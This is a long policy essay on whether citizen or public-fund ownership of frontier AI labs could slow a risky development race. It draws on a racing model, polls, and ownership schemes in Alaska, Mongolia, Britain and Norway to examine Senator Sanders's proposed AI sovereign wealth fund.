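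Economists call this arrangement common ownership. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) offers a way to estimate its possible effects. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. In the model, labs that put more of their chips into research finish sooner but have less time to learn how to make their models safe. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them.

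Each of *N* labs counts only its own fraction of the danger it creates, but keeps the full benefit of getting ahead. It accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the cumulative hazard by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning the market, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs, *r* at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. Nearly all of that comes from competition between the labs, because someone maximizing their joint value would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25%.

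In Gan's baseline, three racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule that maximized the labs' joint value would take 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. Gan doesn't model common ownership, but an owner with equal stakes in all three labs would want to maximize their joint value, and a citizen-owner who also feared for her life would want at least as much caution.

Gan borrowed the 75% assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If racing carries a 25% risk instead, the rule still cuts it to about 4%. But median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%, and below about 12% the model can't reproduce the assumed race.

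Control of one lab would achieve much less. If a single lab slowed to the joint pace, its rivals would reduce research from 50% of their chips to 35%, and the risk would fall only from 75% to 57%. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about restraint by one company. In its model, rivals slow down too if a lab can convincingly commit to caution (UChicago News, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*). The paper also finds that more labs shift resources from safety to speed, and that a cautious public project could make private labs more careful.

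At least 95 investors have put money into both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley's big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026), and Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia hold stakes in both. There is no sign that these investors have slowed either lab. They may want both labs to grow, but most also have little voting power, so this is weak evidence of how owners who could elect directors would act.

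Other research suggests that common owners don't always prefer a slower pace. Joseph Emmens and colleagues found that companies competing for the same workers hire more slowly and innovate more to automate tasks when they share investors, according to the competition policy publication ProMarket. Owners of every lab might likewise accept fewer rival releases but still want AI to replace workers as fast as possible.

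Citizen-owners might also want higher prices. *Common Ownership Around the World* (2026) describes the common ownership hypothesis, that companies with the same large investors have less reason to compete, so they may produce less, charge more, invest less and keep newcomers out. Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* argues for stopping minority stakes and overlapping boards from quietly aligning AI companies' interests. American antitrust law already restricts competitors from sharing directors, which would be a problem for a commission that put its representatives on every lab's board. Congress could write an exemption, but the commission would then need a way to discuss the pace of research without discussing prices.

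Gan thinks the law can separate those two subjects, although the labs haven't yet tried to agree on speed. In September 2026 the five leading labs and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House that commits them to safety controls and outside audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that labs cooperate on safety research, which would be easier to defend but wouldn't stop them from racing.

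American citizens wouldn't own the Chinese labs. If a single owner ran all the American labs as one and faced one equally strong rival abroad, the situation would resemble Gan's two-lab case, where the transition takes about 28 months and the risk is 53%. That is better than three labs racing, but much worse than a rule that binds everyone. Governments have the same problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says countries may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow their own AI development if they think others won't follow.

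Hart and Zingales considered a company whose only rival has already chosen the dirty technology. If the company goes clean, it may lose its customers to the rival and the damage may happen anyway, so its shareholders must decide whether it is acceptable to do harm that somebody else would otherwise do. Many citizens who want caution in general could vote against it at their own lab because they expect a rival lab to do the harm anyway.

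### Alaska's oil dividend

Public ownership might also make people vote for growth. Alaska has the longest experience with this in the United States. In 1976, its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the money. Since 1982, the state has paid nearly every resident, including children, a yearly dividend from the fund.

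In 1999, after oil prices fell, Alaska's government asked voters whether it could spend some of the Permanent Fund's earnings on public services after paying dividends and protecting the fund against inflation. The vote that September was only advisory, but 83% said no, a few weeks before they received dividends of about $1,770 each. Politicians mostly left the money alone until 2016, when Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend roughly in half, to $1,022, during another budget crisis. The state's Supreme Court upheld the cut in 2017.

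Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising a full dividend. The next year he cut public spending heavily, including about $130 million from the University of Alaska, and opponents started a campaign to recall him. Legislators still fight over the size of the dividend every year. It was $3,284 in 2022, including a one-off energy payment, and $1,000 in 2025.

Alaskans have defended their cheques fiercely, even when schools and universities were competing for the money. It is less clear that the dividend made them vote in the oil industry's favour. They declined to repeal an oil tax cut in 2014 and rejected higher oil taxes by about 58% to 42% in 2020, but many Alaskans depend on the industry for work, and the oil companies spent heavily on both campaigns. The fund also holds stocks, bonds and property around the world, so a bad year for Alaskan oil barely affects the next dividend.

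The link between safety decisions and payouts would be much closer with an AI fund. If a safety decision lowered the value of Sanders's fund by 10%, and the fund kept paying out 5%, each year's promised cheque of just over $1,000 would be about $100 smaller. Recipients would notice the smaller cheque immediately, but they would not see an accident that the decision had prevented.

There is little sign that the dividend made Alaskans watch the oil industry more closely. In March 1989, seven years after the payments began, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound. The main citizens' watchdog, a regional advisory council, was set up after the spill. Congress required such a council in 1990, and the company that runs the oil pipeline pays for it. Its members represent coastal towns, fishing businesses, Alaska Native groups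 and others who would suffer from another spill. They were given this role because they lived near the tankers, not because they owned part of the oil wealth.

### What people tell pollsters

In a September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults, 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said it was too fast. About eight in ten respondents said the government should make keeping AI under human control a high priority.

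Most also rated economic growth as highly important, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, Associated Press, 2026). A poll in the same month found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it (*Will AI harm humans?*, CBS News, 2026).

A survey that makes people choose between two good things is a better guide to how they would vote as shareholders. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of hypothetical regulations that varied in three ways, including whether the aim was safety or innovation. People leaned towards caution. They were 12 percentage points more likely to pick a regulation that aimed at safety than one that aimed at innovation, roughly 56% against 44%. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and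 the United States, and too weak in China to rule out chance.

None of these surveys required respondents to pay for the choice they favored, and support can fall when voters would have to pay. Surveys find that most Americans support a carbon tax, but Washington State's voters rejected one by 59% to 41% in 2016 and another by 57% to 43% in 2018. The economists Soren Anderson and Ioana Marinescu and the political scientist Boris Shor estimated that the campaigns had reduced support by 20 percentage points, and that in the average precinct people voted no because they didn't want to pay more for energy. If a campaign against slower AI had the same effect, the 64% would fall to 44%. A lab's managers could pay for such a campaign out of company funds. They would tell citizens how much a delay would cost them, and could add that a Chinese lab would build the same AI first.

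The citizens most likely to vote may care less about safety than other citizens. Lundgren and Tallberg found a weaker preference for safety among people with high incomes, a good education and professional or managerial jobs. Wealthier shareholders already vote much more often than small ones, so if few citizens voted, the result could be less cautious than what the public as a whole would choose.

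## Rules meant to keep ownership spread

Most citizens in Britain and Poland sold their shares and lost the votes that came with them. Lawmakers have tried to prevent this by banning sales, sometimes for only a few years, capping how much one investor may own, or keeping a veto for the government. The longest test of voting shares that nobody can sell began in Alaska in 1971 and is still running.

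### Alaska's unsellable shares

In December 1971, the US Congress settled the land claims of Alaska's indigenous peoples by making them shareholders. The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act set up for-profit corporations and gave them about 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Regional Alaska Native Corporations* (2012), there were 12 regional corporations in Alaska, a 13th for Natives living elsewhere, and more than 200 smaller ones, mostly for villages. The 13th received cash but no land. An eligible Native alive on the day the law passed could receive 100 voting shares in a regional corporation, and most villagers got another 100 in their village corporation. About 79,000 people became regional shareholders.

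Owners couldn't sell their ANCSA stock for 20 years. They also couldn't pledge it for a loan or lose it in bankruptcy, as *Issuing New Stock in ANCSA Corporations* explains. They could leave it to their heirs, but an heir had to be at least one-quarter Native to vote it.

Native leaders came to worry about 1991, when the ban on selling stock would end. Many of the corporations had struggled, at least two had gone bankrupt, and a buyer could have gained a corporation's land by buying its stock. A Senate committee agreed that many shareholders knew too little about corporate business to sell without risking the loss of Native ownership. Congress therefore passed amendments in 1987, which became law in February 1988. They keep the ban in force at each corporation until its shareholders vote to end it. Under the amended act, as given in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 92–203* (1971),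 stock that a non-Native inherits loses its voting rights unless the heir descends from a Native, and regains them if it later passes to someone who qualifies.

A critique in the White House counsel's files, now at the Reagan Library, objected that the 1971 law had assured holders of a fair price from 1991, and that the procedure for ending the ban was complex and burdensome. Lifting the ban takes a majority of all the votes in the corporation, so not voting has the same effect as voting against it. At 60% turnout, just over five-sixths of the votes cast would have to be in favor.

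No corporation has opened its stock to buyers. The number of regional shareholders grew from about 79,000 to more than 111,000 over the 41 years to 2012, through inheritance and some new share issues. A British company losing shareholders at the usual 8% a year would have kept about 3% of its original shareholders over the same period.

### Whether Alaska's owners control their boards

Alaska law makes an election at one of these corporations valid only if at least half of the voting shares take part. A corporation's articles can lower that minimum, but not below a third. Turnout is therefore higher than among individual investors in listed American companies, who vote 28% of their shares. Many corporations hold prize draws for members who vote early. Nine of the 12 also accept ballots that let the board or another proxy holder decide which candidates to vote for, so some of the turnout expresses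 support for the current leadership.

The size of the electorate probably matters more than the prizes. A regional corporation had about 9,300 members on average in 2012, many of them related to one another. A member's vote there is tens of thousands of times more likely to decide an outcome than one vote among 340 million Americans.

Challengers do win board seats. The corporations all use cumulative voting, so when five seats are up for election, a group with just over a sixth of the votes can guarantee itself one. Hallie Bissett told Alaska Public Media that she inherited only three shares in Cook Inlet Region Inc. and won a seat on its board (*ANCSA made only Natives born before December 1971 corporate shareholders*, 2021).

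The boards still change slowly. According to the auditors, 60 of the directors who served in 2001 were still serving in 2011, on boards with 157 seats in total. Terms last three years, so each had faced at least three elections. Nine of the 15 directors at Bering Straits Native Corporation had stayed through the decade, compared with one of nine at Koniag. Almost a fifth of all directors had served more than 20 years, while about half had served fewer than ten. Seven boards recommended their own slate of candidates, often at the corporation's expense, but their directors kept their seats no more often than those at the other five.

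Challengers pay for their own mailings, which can cost thousands of dollars, and they have trouble getting information to campaign on. In 2011 Alaska's Supreme Court ruled that corporations don't have to let shareholders see one another's email addresses, and a lower court held that Arctic Slope Regional Corporation could refuse a shareholder's request for individual executives' pay. Federal securities law doesn't apply while the ban lasts. The corporations must instead send shareholders "substantially all" of the information a listed company would report, but nobody has defined the phrase, and GAO could not tell whether they were complying. The corporations also declined to give GAO their shareholder lists for a survey.

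Profits per shareholder have varied widely. The 12 corporations earned about $368 million on revenue of $8.2 billion in 2010, or some $3,300 per shareholder. Arctic Slope, which produces oil, earned about $14,800 per shareholder and Sealaska about $700. These figures are profits rather than payouts, and several corporations relied heavily on federal contracts that they could win without competition, so the figures are weak evidence of how well members supervise managers. The 13th corporation, which did worst, has been insolvent since 2007, and its members had no way to sell their shares beforehand. As of 2012, it had last held a board election in 2006.

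Two votes at village corporations better show what unsellable shares can do. In 2017 the shareholders of Ukpeagvik Iñupiat Corporation, on Alaska's North Slope, voted to recommend issuing shares to members' descendants. Four years later the board was still studying the proposal. In 2021 the shareholders of Pedro Bay Corporation, which owned land on the planned road to the proposed Pebble copper and gold mine, voted by about nine to one to sell conservation rights that closed the route. That vote restrained a hazardous project, but the board had proposed the sale, a buyer paid roughly $20 million for the rights, and the voters' own salmon were at stake. In neither case did owners force caution on unwilling managers.

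### People born after the shares were handed out

Congress gave shares in Alaska Native corporations only to Natives alive on December 18, 1971. Everyone born later had to wait for a relative to give or leave them stock. Since 1988 shareholders have been able to vote to issue new shares to younger Natives, but doing so shrinks their own dividends and voting power. By 2021 half of the regional corporations had done so, but only about a dozen of the roughly 200 corporations overall had.

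Dividends can be substantial. Afognak Native Corporation paid about $20,000 a year on 100 shares, and some older members elsewhere live partly on dividends. People who wait to inherit shares can have little say and miss other benefits. Justin Mitchak Gatten, a 37-year-old father of four, owned ten inherited shares in Ukpeagvik Iñupiat Corporation, too few to give him much of a voice. He also didn't qualify for the house lots that the corporation reserves for original shareholders.

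Corporations that admitted descendants as shareholders limited the loss to existing shareholders. Sealaska gave elders an extra 100 non-voting shares when it voted in 2007 to enroll their descendants at 18. Doyon issues 30 shares at birth and 70 more at 18. Some of the new stock also lapses when its owner dies, which keeps the share count from growing indefinitely.

A national scheme would face the same problem on a larger scale. About 3.6 million babies are born in the United States each year, so a one-time gift of unsellable AI shares would leave over 70 million people without any of their own after 20 years. Shares that passed to newborns when their owners died would avoid this. But older voters would have to accept that they couldn't leave the shares to their children, and Alaska's experience suggests that writing such a rule at the start is much easier than persuading shareholders to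 adopt it later.

### What disappears along with the market

A share price helps outsiders judge a company's managers, and a takeover lets them replace bad ones. Suppose a company would be worth $100 a share under good managers but trades at $60 under its current ones. An investor can buy control for perhaps $75 a share, replace the managers and gain $25 a share. Managers at other companies see this risk and try harder. If nobody may sell shares, managers face no threat of a takeover, and there is no low share price to attract a buyer. Members of a Native corporation can compare this year's dividend with last year's, but they have no share price to show what informed buyers think the business is worth.

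Removing the threat of a takeover has some benefit for an AI lab. Managers who fear a takeover have to keep the share price high, which can mean releasing a model early. When a takeover isn't a threat, a cautious board can delay a release without risking its position, but a reckless board is equally protected.

A ban on selling only the citizens' shares would have smaller drawbacks than Alaska's did. Founders' special voting rights at SpaceX, Meta and Anthropic already rule out a hostile bid, and other investors' shares would still trade, so there would still be a market price. If a law gave citizens half of the votes, the ban would also stop a founder from buying back a majority from them, which he might otherwise do within months. It wouldn't make citizens better informed or more likely to vote.

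### Mongolia's coal shares

Mongolia gave its citizens shares in Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi, a state company that mines one of the world's largest deposits of coking coal, which is used to make steel. The shares had no votes, and citizens couldn't sell them freely. In April 2011 the government announced a gift of 536 shares to every citizen, and in 2012 parliament set the number at 1,072.

Officials had promised a free market in Mongolians' shares of Erdenes Tavantolgoi. "People can do whatever they want with their shares," said Peter Morrow, a stock exchange board member, in The Moscow Times' *Every Mongolian Gains From IPO* (2011). Officials planned to list the company in Hong Kong, London and Ulaanbaatar, but markets were weak and the listing never happened. Until public trading began, holders could sell only to the government at face value, according to the Mongolian Stock Exchange's *Erdenes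 Tavantolgoi Becomes Closed Joint Stock Company* (2019).

In May 2012, weeks before a parliamentary vote, the government offered one million tugrik for a citizen's whole stake. Tokyo Weekender put this at about $800, which was roughly a quarter of the country's annual output per person. More than a million people accepted, according to an article on assa.mn. Before the 2020 election, the company announced that it would pay dividends. Od observed in *Shares are of real value only when they can be traded* that most of the shareholders who welcomed the news would also be voting.

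The dividends eventually became worth having. A holder was due about 285,000 tugrik (about $80) from the company's 2024 profit, according to the Mongolian Stock Exchange (2025). That is more than a quarter of what sellers got for their whole stake in 2012, although the tugrik has since lost almost two-thirds of its value against the dollar. The scheme has given people who kept their shares a modest claim on the country's coal income.

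Citizen ownership did not work as supervision in Mongolia. In late 2022, officials there disclosed that they were investigating the suspected theft of coal bound for China, which press reports valued at billions of dollars. Suspicion centered on Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi, whose managers and political patrons had supposedly let coal cross the border unrecorded for years. Thousands of people protested in Ulaanbaatar that December, and the government sent a special representative to oversee the company and promised to publish its contracts.

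There is no sign that the company's millions of owners detected anything. GoGo Mongolia's *Earnings Per Share of Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi Stands at MNT 48* put the citizens' stake at 14.75% of 15 billion shares, or 1,072 shares each for about two million people. Each would lose about $70 for every $1 billion stolen, nearly as much as the dividend on 2024's profit. A loss that size would anger an owner but not cover the cost of an investigation, and without votes she could not have used the findings to remove a director. The company also had no share price, so professional investors could not profit from comparing Chinese import records with its sales, as speculators often do with listed companies. The pressure for reform came from street protesters, who did not need shares to take part.

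### Britain's 15% limits

British ministers let shareholders sell but limited how much stock anyone could accumulate. When they privatized the 12 regional electricity companies of England and Wales in December 1990, they barred anyone from holding more than 15% of one. They also kept a golden share in each company, a special share that let the government veto certain changes, such as removing that limit. Hansard's *Regional Electricity Companies* (1990) records an MP asking within weeks whether the limit would last. An official table in Hansard (1995) lists March 31, 1995 as the expiry date.

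The cap kept bidders away for just over four years, but most small investors soon sold their shares anyway, largely to institutions. Ownership remained spread, as each of these institutions stayed below 15%.

Bidders began lining up before the limit ended. The government cleared a £1.2 billion hostile bid for Northern Electric by the conglomerate Trafalgar House, and The Independent reported that City analysts expected a spate of takeovers after March. That bid failed, partly because Northern promised its shareholders large payouts, but later bids succeeded. When ministers approved three more bids that summer, electricity shares soared on a day when most others fell sharply, according to The Independent, so small investors who had kept their shares made a good profit.

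Between 1995 and 1997 buyers took over 11 of the 12 companies, and seven of those went to American utilities. The last, Southern Electric, merged with Scottish Hydro-Electric in 1998. Within about two years of the cap's expiry, control of nearly every company had passed from thousands of shareholders to a single owner.

Ministers could still refuse a buyer on competition grounds. In April 1996 Ian Lang, the trade secretary, blocked bids by the generating companies National Power and PowerGen for two of the regional firms. The following week the government kept the 15% ownership limits on the two generators while an American company was interested in buying National Power, as The Herald's *Who owns the utilities* reported. But a golden share protects a company only if the government chooses to use it. Ministers held golden shares in Jaguar and Britoil, but allowed Ford to buy Jaguar and BP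 to buy Britoil.

Evidence is mixed on whether such protections hurt companies. Oxera's *Special rights of public authorities in privatised EU companies* (2018) cites a study whose results fit the view that golden shares weaken performance by leaving investors unsure when the government will intervene. In *Government Control of Privatized Firms* (2008), Bortolotti and Faccio measured government control of 141 companies, counting both the votes that governments kept and their golden shares, and concluded that it didn't lower the companies' market value.

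A voting cap could do much more at a lab than Elon Musk's gift of shares if it applied to the founder, but its effect would depend heavily on its wording. Musk has about 82% of SpaceX's votes and everyone else has 18%. If a rule limited him to 15% of all existing votes, he would still win whenever fewer than five-sixths of the other votes were cast against him. If it limited him to 15% of the votes counted, he would have about 3 votes to the others' 18. The rule would also have to stop him from passing stock to allies, as Czech fund managers did when they faced the same kind of limit.

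### European rulings against golden shares

European judges removed many of these protections because they discouraged investors from other member states. On June 4, 2002, the European Court of Justice struck down French and Portuguese golden share rules and upheld Belgian ones (Bower, 2002, *European Court of Justice rules on 'golden shares'*). The Belgian rules survived because they were narrow. A minister could object only to certain deals involving gas pipelines and other energy assets, within a short deadline and for stated reasons that a court could review. *European Court of Justice Issues Judgments on "Golden Shares"*, by the law firm Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering (2002), concluded that governments could now protect privatized companies only in very limited circumstances.

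In 2003 the European Court of Justice ruled against Britain over its rules for BAA, the airport operator. BAA needed the government's consent to sell an airport, and nobody could hold more than 15% of its voting shares. The court found that these rules restricted the free movement of capital, and noted that Britain had chosen not to argue that the public interest required them. The Spanish infrastructure company Ferrovial led a takeover of BAA in 2006, three years after the cap ended.

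These judgments don't apply in the United States, where the government took a golden share in U.S. Steel in June 2025 as a condition of its sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. That September, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, reportedly after the commerce secretary threatened to use the share's veto. A single share let the government change a specific decision against management's wishes, but the power belonged to the administration rather than to citizens. A similar share in an AI lab could let the government block the release of a model, but whoever won the next election would decide when to use it.

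### When a lock expires

Temporary locks are the only restriction American lawmakers have so far placed on citizens' AI shares. Stock given to Trump Accounts stays locked for at most five years. SpaceX plans to give its share per child in December 2026. Lin reported that Musk will add his in June 2027, when his own lock-up ends.

The lock is shorter for older teenagers because it ends in December of the year they turn 17. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, has promised one share each to more than two million children aged 11 to 17 in lower-income areas, also starting in December. A recipient who turned 17 in 2026 could sell within weeks. If the company's 70 million shares are spread evenly by age, about 19 million will become available to sell in yearly batches by the end of 2030, and the other 51 million a year later.

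Newly listed companies offer a guide to what happens when limits on selling shares end. Their founders and early investors usually promise not to sell for about six months, an agreement called a lockup. Laura Field and Gordon Hanka examined 1,948 lockups agreed between 1988 and 1997. When they expired, share prices fell by about 1.5% over three days relative to the market, and trading volume rose by 40% and stayed at that level. The fall is small because investors know the date in advance, and prices don't always fall. Facebook's share price dropped 6% when its first lockup ended in August 2012, but rose by more than 12% that November, when a lockup covering many more shares ended.

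The children's shares are unlikely to move SpaceX's price much. If a third of families sold as soon as the largest batch unlocked, 17 million shares would reach the market, or about 0.13% of the company. Musk owns roughly 45% of SpaceX, so the lock on his stake covers many times more shares.

The lock protects the children's votes for a few years but not their savings, since they can't sell if the price collapses. Musk has promised another share each year, and if every gift is locked for five years, children will always have a few shares they can't sell. Five rounds of 70 million shares would be about 2.6% of SpaceX's stock today and less than 0.6% of its votes.

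## A single public fund that votes for everyone

When one public fund holds shares for the whole country, citizens have no stock to sell. The fund's staff do the voting, so it hardly matters that few citizens would read a company's ballot. The fund also has enough at stake to study a decision properly, unlike any single citizen.

The drawback is that a few officials control half of the votes from the first day. Czech fund managers gained a similar position by collecting citizens' coupons, and those citizens couldn't remove them. Officials of a public fund should at least answer to voters, but how far they do depends on who appoints and dismisses them and what goals the law sets for them.

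### Sanders's commission

Senator Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would take half of every class of stock at any company with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts. The U.S. Senate text combines the receipts of businesses under common control, so a lab can't get below the threshold by splitting up. Whenever a company later issues more stock, including stock it pays to employees, it would have to issue the same amount to the fund. Buying back its own shares wouldn't reduce what it owes. The threshold is low for this industry. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) lists Tesla, Waymo, Nvidia and Dell among the companies that would be covered.

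Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would appoint them with the Senate's consent, but only from lists supplied by congressional leaders. The Senate majority leader would supply the names for the chair, a labor representative, an AI expert, and someone from public safety or national security. The Speaker of the House would supply the names for the vice-chair, a specialist in managing large funds, and a privacy expert. The U.S. Senate summary of the bill calls these lists bipartisan, but the minority party would only have a right to be consulted, and only on five of the seats. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party. The bill sets no minimum length for a list, so a majority leader who submitted a single name would in effect make the appointment.

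All seven commissioners serve five-year terms that would start and end at about the same time, so a president and Congress of the same party could replace the whole commission at once. Federal Reserve governors, by comparison, serve 14-year terms that expire two years apart. The president may remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but this limit may not hold. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump dismiss members of several independent agencies with similar protection while their lawsuits continued.

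Commissioners can't own AI stock, can't have worked for a covered company in the previous two years, and can't join one for five years after they leave. These strict rules would also exclude most people who have recently built a frontier model.

The commission casts all of the fund's votes and must use them to elect as many directors as it can. It must publish its votes at least quarterly. A separate annual report is meant to cover what happens inside the boardrooms, but the clause refers to positions taken by commissioners who sit on company boards. Another clause bars commissioners from sitting on those boards, so under a literal reading the report would be empty.

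The act gives the commission and its directors five unranked goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. A director may pursue them even when this costs the company money, and other shareholders can't sue over it. A fund director who voted to hold back a model for outside testing would therefore be safer from lawsuits than an ordinary director. But a commission that cared mostly about jobs could use the same authority to vote for moving faster.

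The commission may not vote its shares in competing companies in any way that coordinates, or has the effect of coordinating, their competitive conduct. This rule undercuts the best argument for owning every lab, which is that a common owner could in principle slow the race between them, as Gan's model suggests. If the commission elected directors at OpenAI and Anthropic who all demanded the same six-month delay, a shareholder could argue that it had broken the rule. Congress would need to exempt safety decisions explicitly.

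The annual payment is less certain than the votes. The act authorizes Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, minus running costs, on payments to citizens or on services such as health care and housing, but Congress would still have to pass the spending. According to Roll Call, Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends and acknowledged that many AI firms aren't yet profitable. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, support the fund but expect only tens of billions of dollars a year in dividends. Dividends of $50 billion would give each resident about $150 instead of $1,000.

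Finally, the Federal Trade Commission would have to make companies separate their AI work from everything else within 90 days. The AI company couldn't run, finance or share directors with any other kind of business, and no company in another business could hold it. Read literally, this would force Amazon and Google to sell their stakes in Anthropic, which would remove the conflict of interest in owning a lab while selling it computing power. Anthropic would also lose one of the two directors who sat on its safety committee in October, Vas Narasimhan, unless he gave up running Novartis.

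### Would half of the stock be enough?

Because the act copies every class of stock, a founder's ten-vote shares would no longer guarantee control. The fund would hold exactly half of the votes, so a tie would require every other shareholder to vote against it, and in practice they never all vote. The table below assumes that founders vote all their shares, that other investors vote 80% of theirs, and that any new AI company would keep its parent's share classes.

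| Company | Founders' votes after the tax | Other investors' votes | Fund's share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's AI business | 41% | 9% | 50.9% |
| Meta's AI business | 30.5% | 19.5% | 52.0% |
| Alphabet's AI business | about 26% | about 24% | about 52.5% |
| Anthropic (three of seven seats) | about 29% | about 21% | about 52% |

So the fund would usually win a contested election, though at SpaceX its margin would be only about two percentage points of the votes cast. At Anthropic it would win only three of the seven seats. If it deadlocked with the Long-Term Benefit Trust over the other four, the trust's sitting directors would stay and outnumber the fund's directors four to three.

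The act would give the fund the rights attached to existing shares, but not rights set by contract. If the OpenAI Foundation's right to appoint directors belongs to a class of shares, the fund would get an equal say. If that right comes from something else, such as a contract, the fund might hold half of OpenAI's shares and elect no directors. Founders of other companies could exploit the same gap. Since 2024 Delaware has let companies sign agreements that give particular shareholders a veto over board decisions, and a founder who expected the tax could ask for such an agreement.

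Congress could avoid this by legislating the board seats directly. *First, Do No Harm* (2026), the AI plan from Abdul El-Sayed's Senate campaign in Michigan, calls for democratic control of half the seats on each lab's board, plus one. It cites Norway's board seats at the oil company Equinor as a precedent. Norway owns 67% of Equinor, but its policy is to keep ministers and civil servants off the boards of state companies and to act through votes at shareholder meetings.

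### Norway, Intel and Anthropic's own fund

Norway's oil fund, the usual model for a public fund, is designed to avoid controlling the companies it invests in. It manages well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen, according to media scholar Ethan Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026). Parliament sets the legal framework, the finance ministry writes the investment mandate, and a branch of the central bank decides how to vote. The fund invests only outside Norway and may not own more than 10% of any listed company's voting shares. It publishes its votes five days before each meeting and explains any votes against the board.

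The fund is a well-informed minority shareholder. In February 2024 it backed a request for Apple to report on its use of AI, which failed with about 37% of the votes. In November 2025 it opposed a Tesla pay package for Elon Musk worth up to $1 trillion, which passed with more than 75% of the votes. The fund's policy is to favor one vote per share, but at Meta it can't outvote Zuckerberg, who holds 61% of the votes.

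Supporters and critics of a public AI fund both cite Norway's oil-financed wealth fund. Wilkins and Tucker note that Norway's government has told the fund to press more than 7,000 companies to reach net-zero emissions by 2050. Nathan Sanders (a data scientist, not the senator) and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, reply that the fund's large stakes in oil companies don't seem to have made those companies greener. Both claims can be true, because a shareholder with a few percent of a company can ask for a policy without getting it.

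Norway's politicians have also changed the fund's rules when following them threatened its investments. The fund's ethics council can recommend selling shares in companies linked to serious abuses. In November 2025 parliament suspended that process pending a review, after the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, warned that it might force the fund to sell its stakes in the largest technology companies, some of which sell services to Israel's government. These large companies are among those whose AI work a public shareholder might most want to restrain.

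In August 2025 the US government converted $8.9 billion of promised grants into 9.9% of Intel, a chipmaker at the center of the AI industry. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on nearly everything. By July 2026 the stake was worth five times what the government had paid, according to Wilkins and Tucker, but it gives the public no oversight. Two weeks before the deal, Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, which shows that a president can pressure a company without the government owning any of it.

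Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds about 5% of the company in shares that carry no general voting rights. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. At a company value of $1.5 trillion, 5% is worth $75 billion. The money could go to nonprofits or directly to groups of people, such as workers displaced by AI. None of the equity may be used for lobbying or political donations.

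The fund is a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic. Delaware law generally stops a company from voting its own stock through a subsidiary, so the fund couldn't have supervised Anthropic even with ordinary shares. Three days after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted that Anthropic hadn't disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its support. The fund could do a great deal of good as a charity, but Anthropic's board decides how much stock it gets, and that is the board it might need to restrain.

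### Owner, regulator and customer

A government that owns half of a lab also regulates it and buys its products. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute objects that a regulator can't stay neutral about companies it partly owns (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*).

The conflict already exists in a weaker form. The federal government takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, and it still regulates companies. If it also owned half of the stock, its claim on each dollar of pre-tax profit would rise to about 60 cents (21 cents in tax and half of the remaining 79). If a testing rule cut the value of the fund's $7 trillion portfolio by 2%, the fund would lose $140 billion on paper.

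Sanders and Schneier expect fund managers in that position to back chip sales as eagerly as private investors do. Reason worries instead that directors who may ignore the company's finances will ruin it. The text of the act supports Reason's concern, because the only financial goal it sets is solvency. But Alaskans have fought hard for their dividend, which suggests that political pressure would push managers in the direction Sanders and Schneier expect. The outcome would depend largely on whether the payments ever became big enough to matter to the people receiving them.

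American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* argues that labs would use the government's seat on their boards to lobby for rules that keep newcomers out, and that suppliers would compete for the White House's favor instead of on quality. The $200 million threshold adds to the danger for newcomers, since the government would own half of each established lab and none of a start-up that threatened it. The act forbids spending the fund's money to rescue a failing AI company, but Congress could still use other money.

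Zuckerman suspects that the labs welcome a public stake as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. This is plausible for a small stake. A company that gives away 5% of its stock comes out ahead if friendlier policy raises its value by a little over 5%, while one that gives away half needs its value to double just to break even. Zuckerman's suspicion therefore fits Sam Altman's reported 5% offer much better than Sanders's bill, which no lab has endorsed.

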